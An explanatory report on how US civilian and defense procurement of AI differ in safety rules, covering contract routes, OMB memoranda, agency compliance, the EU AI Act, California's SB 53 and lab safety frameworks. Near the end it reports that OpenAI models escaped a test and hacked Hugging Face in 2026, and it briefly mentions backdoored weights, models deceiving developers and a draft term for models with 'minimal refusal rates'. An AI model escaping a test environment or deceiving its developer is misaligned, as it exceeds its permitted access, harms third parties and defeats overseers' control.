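# How safety requirements differ between civilian and defense procurement of AI

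## How governments buy AI and what a safety requirement is

Government procurement of artificial intelligence is the purchase by public bodies of AI systems, or access to them, from private companies. A safety requirement is a condition placed on such a system before or during its use, such as a test it has to pass, a security standard for its network, or a list of forbidden uses. The United States has one set of requirements for civilian agencies, such as a tax office or a veterans' hospital, and for products on the open market, and another for weapons, intelligence and classified systems. Other governments make a similar distinction, but the US government has published the most about both sets and changed them most in 2025 and 2026.

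The US Defense Department, also called the Pentagon, has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. It has bought software that recognizes objects in images for years, but its dealings with frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are newer. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

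### Four routes to a government user

Government officials can get access to an AI model through at least four routes, and the route determines who has a contract with whom. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that judging whether a vendor's "red lines" are enforceable requires knowing the route.

The US government traditionally buys AI through a direct contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its main rulebook for purchases. The FAR supplies standard clauses on changes, termination and disputes, and a defense supplement adds more. A vendor can try to negotiate limits on how the government uses its product. Enforcing those limits is harder, because the government can end the contract at will or order changes to the work, and a vendor that objects usually has to keep working during the dispute. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, traces that duty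 to a standard disputes clause, which requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is over. The remedy is usually money, and Tillipman expects it to arrive months or years after the contested use.

A vendor that stops work anyway also damages its past-performance record, which officials consult before awarding the next contract. Both pressures may have influenced Google in Project Maven, a Defense Department contract for recognizing objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. Management refused, and later chose not to seek follow-on work. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, though the contract is not public.

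An other transaction agreement is a legally binding agreement outside the FAR, most often for research or a prototype. Congress gave this authority to DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, in 1989 and to the whole department in 1991. Fifteen civilian agencies also have versions of it. DARPA's training course *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026) lists the rules that do not apply to these agreements: the competition statute, cost accounting standards, the Contract Disputes Act, the FAR's clauses on termination and changes, and the duty to pass terms down to subcontractors. Criminal law, civil rights law and export controls still apply.

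Most of that list concerns price and procedure, and none of it is a rule about how an AI model behaves. Choosing an other transaction therefore does not by itself lower a model's testing standard, but it does remove the default terms. If a FAR contract does not address an issue, a standard clause often fills the gap. The parties to an other transaction have little to fall back on, and DARPA points out that they lack even the supporting commercial law that private buyers and sellers have. The defense supplement's cybersecurity clauses also do not apply unless the parties add them. Still, *Other Transactions*, a Defense Acquisition University reference page, says these are not "anything goes" instruments. Spending law applies, buyers should use competition where practicable, and Congress's auditor has limited power to review whether an agency used one improperly.

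AI companies tend to like other transaction agreements. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they find the Defense Department an attractive customer despite its standard contracts. They prefer terms they can negotiate. Anthropic described its 2025 award from the department as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

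The terms the labs negotiated with the department are partly public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. All four labs could receive briefings on military missions and test datasets for military uses. In return they were to advise the department on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of coming models. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks, so the absence proves little. Under this route, labs selling similar models to the same office could end up with different limits. The terms can also last beyond the prototype stage, since the law lets the department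 take a prototype project into production without a new competition.

Agencies can also get a model through a cloud company or a reseller. The agency signs with the seller and is bound by the lab's conditions only if the sale includes them as license terms. The lab sets its limits in its own agreement with the cloud company, but the cloud company runs the servers and can close the account. The lab may learn of a breach only if that agreement gives it access to the records.

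The lab is usually furthest away when its model sits inside the product of a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract and assembles the parts. Anthropic's model Claude entered classified work like this. In late 2024 the company made it available on a platform run by the data-analysis firm Palantir and cleared up to the level "secret", and Scientific American describes it as the first large language model known to operate inside classified systems. In such a case the lab's direct agreement with the government, if it has one, may not control how soldiers use the model. The terms that count can sit in a private contract between the lab and the prime, as Tillipman explains, with different rights and different leverage. (Claude's classified role was ending by autumn 2026: the department was about to move all such work to other models by October, as Vincent reported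 in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).)

Whatever the procurement route, a vendor's last resort is to withdraw, but it may not be able to do so when the customer is the military. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it. The White House also addresses the risk of losing access in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, a policy on AI for national security, where it promises a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict".

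### Where the civilian rules stop

The route does not decide which body of safety rules applies. For most of the US civilian rules on AI, the deciding question is whether the AI is part of a national security system. Congress defined that term in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. It covers an information system that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses or operates, if the system's function or use

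- involves intelligence activities,
- involves code-making or code-breaking for national security,
- involves command and control of military forces,
- involves equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon, or
- is critical to carrying out a military or intelligence mission directly.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

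The definition does not depend on which department owns the system. A State Department tool that searches classified cables qualifies, though diplomats are civilians. An Army payroll tool normally does not, because Congress excluded "routine administrative and business applications" and named payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. This exclusion narrows only the last category in the definition, systems critical to a mission. A payroll tool for intelligence officers may still qualify as involving intelligence activities, and one that runs permanently on a classified network qualifies because of the network.

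The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for agencies, based its AI policy on this definition. Its two memoranda of April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it, exclude AI that serves as a component of a national security system (Thomson Reuters, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements*, 2025). Outside that exclusion, the memorandum on use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies to the military departments as it does to any other agency. It can therefore cover one use of a model, such as answering questions about leave in a personnel office, but not another, such as summarizing intercepted messages in an intelligence cell.

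The line between routine and mission uses is blurry in places. Logistics is listed as a routine application, which plainly fits software that reorders printer paper for a base, but software that decides which front-line unit gets ammunition first looks much more like part of the mission. According to The Intercept, the 2025 agreements with the frontier labs covered logistics, intelligence and "warfighting" (the documents' term) together. The contract alone will therefore not always show which rules apply.

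Some duties do depend on which department uses the AI. Agencies had to submit inventories of their individual AI uses by December 22, 2025, but the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the whole Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Army's payroll tool can fall under the civilian rules on managing risk and still not appear in the inventory outsiders would use to find it.

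### Five things people mean by "safe"

Officials, engineers and AI companies use the word "safety" for at least five different properties, and much of the argument over military AI comes from people switching between these meanings.

The simplest safety requirement is reliability, which means the system does its job well enough under the conditions where people will use it. A translation tool, for example, has to get the meaning right on a bad phone line as well as in a quiet office.

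Security against attack means protecting the system from people who want to steal from it, corrupt it or shut it down. AI gives attackers additional ways to do this. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, warn that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can carry a hidden backdoor or the effects of poisoned training data into a finished product.

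Harm to the public means harm to people affected by a model's output, such as someone who loses a benefit or is put on a list of suspects because of it. US civilian rules classify AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Compliance with the law of war is a separate matter. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The law places these duties on people, so the practical question is whether they can still meet them when using a machine.

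A vendor's limits on use are the company's own choice, and they can forbid things that every law permits.

A hypothetical tool labels vehicles in aerial video. It is reliable and secure, since it labels 97 out of 100 vehicles correctly in trials and runs on a well-defended network. A commander then treats the label "truck" as sufficient reason for a strike. Although the label is correct, it doesn't show who is driving, so the strike may well be unlawful. Even if analysts check the driver and the strike is lawful, this use breaks the vendor's terms if they prohibit targeting. If a civilian agency uses the same tool, with unchanged code, to follow the cars of people who attended a protest, the law of war no longer applies and the main problem becomes harm to the public.

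### Testing a system and authorizing it

Assurance is the evidence and process that justify confidence that a system will work as required. Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, in which staff measure a system's performance and limits before and after fielding it. The longer official phrase adds verification, which checks that engineers built what the specification called for, and validation, which checks that the result suits the actual job.

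AI is harder to test than ordinary software. Conventional programs usually give the same output for the same input, but many AI models do not, and their behavior varies with the data they receive, so testers cannot try every case. Lugo and Davis add that performance can drift as missions and surroundings change. A test result therefore applies only to the model version and conditions tested, and a buyer whose vendor updates the model every few months has to keep testing.

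An authorization to operate is an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. It does not certify that the system works, though people often speak as if it did. An official could sign one for a chatbot that no one has tested on its intended task, and a model with excellent test scores can go unused because no official has signed one for it. For software that changes often, the Defense Department also has a continuous authorization, which relies on ongoing monitoring instead of a new review for each release.

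Either kind of demand can be waived, meaning formally dropped in a particular case. A rule is therefore weak evidence of actual practice unless we know who can waive it and how often they do.

### Usage policies and technical safeguards

A usage policy is a company's written rules on what customers may do with its models. Technical safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model does, whatever the contract permits. The consumer version of ChatGPT has both. OpenAI bans the public from using its models to develop weapons of mass destruction, and ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to rank targets for drone strikes, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

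A company can keep its written prohibitions while removing much of what stops users from breaking them. A contract document discussed in the same article could have this effect, because it describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Defense Department both say that the wording comes from a draft and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. The episode is decent evidence that the department wanted such a term in early 2026, but it does not reliably show that the department got one.

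A safeguard's value to the vendor depends a good deal on whose computers run the model. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. Filters and monitoring run alongside the model, and whoever operates the servers can change them or switch them off. OpenAI says that its classified deployment is cloud-only and that it keeps control of the filters, with its own cleared staff involved. Anthropic, by contrast, told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, the company cannot see how they are used and has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Each company had a reason to describe its control as it did, since OpenAI was answering critics who thought it had given up control and Anthropic was answering a government that accused it of meddling in operations. The two accounts can both be true because the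 deployments differ.

A safeguard can conflict with the contract even when the vendor fully controls it. An "any lawful use" clause lets the department use a model for any purpose the law allows, but the vendor's filter might block a lawful request. Tillipman asks whether the clause or the filter would then prevail, and finds no answer in the terms OpenAI has published.

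## What civilian agencies must do before they use AI

Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) contain most of the AI-specific rules for US civilian agencies. M-25-21 covers using AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. Both are White House instructions to agencies, not statutes. The strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, so an agency has to classify each use before it knows which requirements it must meet.

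### Which uses are high-impact

A use is high-impact under M-25-21 if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
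- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how an agency uses it. The same language model is presumably high-impact when it translates an asylum seeker's answers in an interview, but not when it translates a cafeteria notice. Vought, the OMB director who signed the memorandum, wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

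M-25-21 lists fifteen categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Several concern physical safety, such as traffic control, medical diagnosis, and robots or vehicles that could badly injure someone. Many of the others concern the government's power over individuals, including identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime, scoring visa and asylum applicants for risk, deciding benefit claims, and hiring and firing federal staff. The list also includes attacks that could injure people, although military weapons will usually fall under the exclusion for national security systems.

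An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing to its chief AI officer, a post every agency must fill, why a particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule the official and must give the written explanation to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.

Whether M-25-21's definition covers a use of AI can depend on the words "a principal basis". Suppose an investigator weighs an AI fraud score alongside bank records and an interview before stopping a payment. The score could easily be one of several principal bases for that decision, but it is less likely to be the main one. A footnote in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the text of M-25-22, cites M-25-21 for the definition but words the test as "the primary basis". An official who relied on that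 footnote could conclude that the definition doesn't cover the fraud score.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, objects to the "principal basis" test. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler argues that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would be much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The second test is clearer, but it would also cover many trivial uses.

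### The minimum practices

For example, a benefits agency might want a model to score claims for likely fraud. Fraud detection is on the presumed list, so if the score largely determines which payments stop, the agency has to carry out all the minimum practices.

Before deploying a model, a civilian agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and write a plan for reducing the risks. If the agency lacks the vendor's code, model or data, as is often the case, memorandum M-25-21 lets it query the model and check the answers, or give the vendor evaluation data and get results back. The vendor's results are weaker evidence, because a vendor that has seen the test data can tune the model to it. The memorandum sets no pass mark, so the agency decides how many errors, such as false accusations of fraud, are tolerable.

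The agency also has to write an impact assessment. This covers the model's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It has to describe the data behind the model, including any information about legally protected groups, and explain why the data suit the job. It also has to include a schedule for reassessment.

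Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk, but the reviewer has no veto. That official's signature completes the assessment. Vought tells agencies to make the decision at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone accountable for the mission outcome. That person knows the work but may also be the one who most wants to use the tool. The signature is separate from the authorization to operate, so the fraud model needs both.

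Once the model is running, staff must keep testing it and periodically review its use, "where feasible", to find drops in performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. Operators need periodic training specific to that system. For fraud examiners, this would presumably include what a score of 80 means and how often such a score is wrong.

Agencies must provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. A person does not have to approve every output. M-25-21 gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and so cannot wait for approval.

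A claimant who loses a payment because of the score must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, "when appropriate". The agency can use its existing appeals process. But M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell claimants that AI played a part, and people who don't know about the score will struggle to challenge it. The agency must also, where appropriate, give users and the public a way to send feedback (a comment form could be enough) and take that feedback into account.

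If a high-impact use does not meet these practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function until it complies. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the function permanently. This duty took effect on April 3, 2026, a year after memorandum M-25-21 was issued. OMB can demand the records, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using the AI. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably could not sue over a skipped test.

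The agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the practices for a particular system, or exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration by certifying it. The agency must still apply the practices to the pilot where practicable, and should let people who interact with the AI opt out when possible.

### What goes into the contract

Vendors hold much of the evidence an agency needs for an impact assessment, and M-25-22 directs agencies to get it through their contracts. The rules apply to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them.

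While planning a purchase, the agency brings together staff from fields such as procurement, security, privacy and law. They identify the foreseeable uses and make a first judgment on whether any is likely to be high-impact. The solicitation must disclose that judgment where practicable. If a high-impact use is likely, the agency must also tell vendors what documentation it will want. It must then test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before it chooses one.

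The contract itself has to

- bar the vendor permanently from training commercially available AI on the agency's nonpublic data without its consent,
- let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter,
- give the agency the access and time it needs for independent evaluation,
- describe the vendor's own testing procedures,
- ensure compliance with the minimum practices for any high-impact use, and
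- protect the agency against becoming locked in to one vendor.

M-25-22 is stricter than M-25-21 about test data. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real cases as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to them. The agency can let the vendor run the tests, but must watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable.

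The rules on updates are looser. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should also consider requiring notice of new features. It is odd that these terms are optional, because for a model that changes every few months they matter about as much as the first round of tests.

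M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products that contain AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. Agencies write most of their AI terms contract by contract. However, the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing schedules, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026 (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026).

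### The order on ideological bias

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers the outputs of large language models, which the April memoranda barely address. OMB's guidance under the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to write two principles into their contracts for these models. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

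Agencies must request four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a card summarizing the model or its data, guides for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that break the principles. If the planned use calls for it, they can request more information, such as the hidden instructions the model receives, the filters on its output, the vendor's bias tests, or any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Where practicable, they should not demand the model's weights. The contract should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

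The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right, because an agency can meet the minimum by collecting documents that the vendor wrote, without running its own bias tests. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, though they should do so before they exercise an option to extend. The requested documents are still useful beyond the question of bias, because an agency can also use a model card with test scores and known risks in an impact assessment.

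### Who is exempt, and what still binds the Defense Department

The bias guidance excludes national security systems, as the two April memoranda do, but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption. Neither M-25-22 nor the minimum practices in M-25-21 apply to them, even for ordinary office software. Vought only encourages them to adopt those minimum practices. The bias guidance has no separate exemption for intelligence agencies, so it seems to cover a chatbot they buy for unclassified office work, as long as the chatbot is not part of a national security system.

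The Defense Department as a whole has no such exemption. It is exempt from the inventory, and it can leave the list of its most important AI uses out of the AI strategy it has to publish, but most of the other duties remain for AI outside national security systems. It has to

- classify its uses and carry out the minimum practices for those that are high-impact,
- publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions to rebut the presumption,
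- have a chief AI officer, a governance board and a public compliance plan,
- follow M-25-22 when it buys AI, and
- put the bias terms into its contracts for language models.

A model used to decide which applicants get an interview for a civilian job on an Army base is high-impact and requires the same testing and appeals as it would at the Labor Department. The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also part of the Defense Department, but the wider exemption for intelligence agencies applies to them.

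Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), treats the Defense Department as bound by memorandum M-25-22. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. According to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026), GAO found Defense unprepared to meet the memorandum's provision on sharing such lessons. Three large civilian buyers, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, were also unprepared.

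### What changed from the 2024 rules

The 2025 memoranda replaced a pair from the Biden administration. The older memorandum on use, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. The new version merged them and raised the threshold. Under the old rules, it was enough for AI to "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). FedScoop reported that the list of examples no longer includes election integrity or the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent.

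The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the new approach as more flexible and agency-driven. It keeps many of the earlier requirements, including testing, impact assessments and monitoring. Agencies had plenty of notice, since the 2024 rules set a deadline of December 1, 2024 for similar practices, with extensions on request, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

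### What agencies have done in practice

The 2025 inventories, which agencies began to publish in January 2026, show how they were using AI before the deadline. Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 (12.3 percent) were high-impact. A year earlier, 351 uses (16.5 percent) were in the old rights and safety categories. Veterans Affairs had 215 high-impact uses in 2025, including tools that summarize clinical data and a voice bot for its call center, according to Government Executive (2026).

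In agencies' inventories, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure measures how complete the reports are, and an agency may have run a test without reporting it or reported a poor one. Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and Brookings warns that some offices are unsure what to include.

Brookings also matched over 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including a tool that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop reported that agencies overrode the presumption for 110 uses across the whole inventory.

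When the April 3 deadline passed, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The results varied a lot:

| Agency | High-impact uses around or after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one, a tool that removes personal information from records; reported no active use out of compliance |
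| NASA | Reported proper guardrails for its only one, but the inventory showed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one of three; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
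| Homeland Security | Posted no update until July |
| Justice | Had still posted no update in August |

Veterans Affairs is the best evidence that a large agency can at least complete the paperwork. Other agencies often changed an AI use's label or status instead. Some of those changes are probably correct, since a general office assistant like Copilot is presumably not usually a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

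Homeland Security's changes to its AI inventory are harder to defend. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the department's July list with its January one. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and had deleted the safeguard entries it had already filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", which exempts it from the full requirements, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, listed in January as not yet deployed, had been running since June 2025.

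Other changes were consistent with the purpose of the rules. Homeland Security reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated noncitizens' likelihood of absconding from one to five since 2019. The department did not explain the retirement, so it is unclear whether the minimum practices led to it.

FedScoop found that in January the Justice Department's FBI had nine high-impact AI uses deployed and had not completed the required practices for any of them. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* adds that work on the practices was under way and that the department had withheld some information from its inventory. Without an update, outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI has finished that work, stopped using the tools, or kept using them without finishing it.

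The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026, its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better and to have an AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). M-25-21 had required major agencies to have a board by early July 2025.

The guidance itself also has gaps. GAO compared it with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in government use of AI. The guidance gave direction on two of them (staff skills and expanding AI with privacy protections in place) but did not fully address the other eight, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

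What counts as high-impact AI may be changing in federal hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal personnel policy, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM considers software that screens résumés typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact and all the minimum practices apply.

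This reading is defensible, but it depends on staff having time to read the files, a task the software is supposed to spare them. An IT official at the Agriculture Department has said that cuts make keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If hiring offices are in the same position, many of their tools will be high-impact by OPM's own test, however the agency labels them.

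## What the law asks of AI sold on the commercial market

A private employer that screens résumés with AI does not have to follow OMB's minimum practices, and Congress has passed no general law that requires the employer or its vendor to test the software. Older laws still apply, so applicants can sue if the tool rejects them because of their race. The rules written for commercial AI come mostly from the European Union, a few US states and the labs. Since June 2026, US national security agencies have also had a say in when the most capable models go on sale.

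### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to public bodies in the EU. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next tier down is a high-risk category, which covers many of the same decisions as the US high-impact category, including those about hiring, exam scores, credit and access to public services. But the two categories can classify the same product differently. OPM's reading of the US category excludes many résumé screeners, and the AI Act has no close counterpart to that reading. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile individuals, so a résumé screener would rarely qualify.

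Most of the high-risk duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the product or sells it under its own name. It must

- identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the product against measures it chose in advance,
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias,
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs,
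- give buyers instructions that state the product's accuracy and known limits,
- design the product so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it, and
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

Before a product is sold, a conformity assessment checks it against these requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, such as résumé screening, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An outside body gets involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the product and report serious incidents to the authorities.

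The buyer, or "deployer", has to follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and keep the logs. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which M-25-21 does not require of US agencies. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a buyer also takes on the provider's duties if it sells the system under its own brand, modifies it substantially, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A company that builds a résumé screener out of a general chatbot would meet the last condition.

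None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The amendment hardly changed the duties themselves. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents it as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

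The duties on general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds more for models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider then has to

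- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave,
- assess and reduce systemic risks,
- report serious incidents, and
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So in late 2026, a company that trains a frontier model must meet more requirements under EU law than a company that sells a hiring tool, although the hiring tool probably makes more decisions about individual people.

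### State law on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, addresses catastrophic risks rather than harms such as biased résumé screening. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

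A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it secures the model's weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send summaries of its risk assessments for internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

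The developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold for large developers. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

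SB 53 makes two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a defense contract forbids a developer to disclose information that SB 53 requires it to publish, the contract presumably takes precedence. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect national security, though they must normally describe what they removed and why.

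In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law's definitions help explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves one of the outcomes above. A model that deceives its own developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

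California's attorney general opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the governor released next steps toward mandatory safety standards. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

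### The labs' own frameworks

The major labs wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. They work in roughly the same way. The lab defines a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. It runs evaluations to see how close a new model comes to that threshold. These can be exams, attempts to get around the safeguards, or trials that compare people working with and without the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the lab is supposed to add safeguards and tighten security before release. It publishes much of this in a system card, a long document that accompanies the model.

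Under SB 53, a large developer still sets its own risk thresholds, chooses the tests and judges the results. The law requires it to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, but not to hire any, and a framework with lenient thresholds could still comply. The main change is that a developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own rules.

So far, watchdog groups seem to do much of the checking, by comparing what a lab publishes with what it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its latest models (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Readers of published documents can fairly easily catch a missing assessment but are much less likely to catch a poor one.

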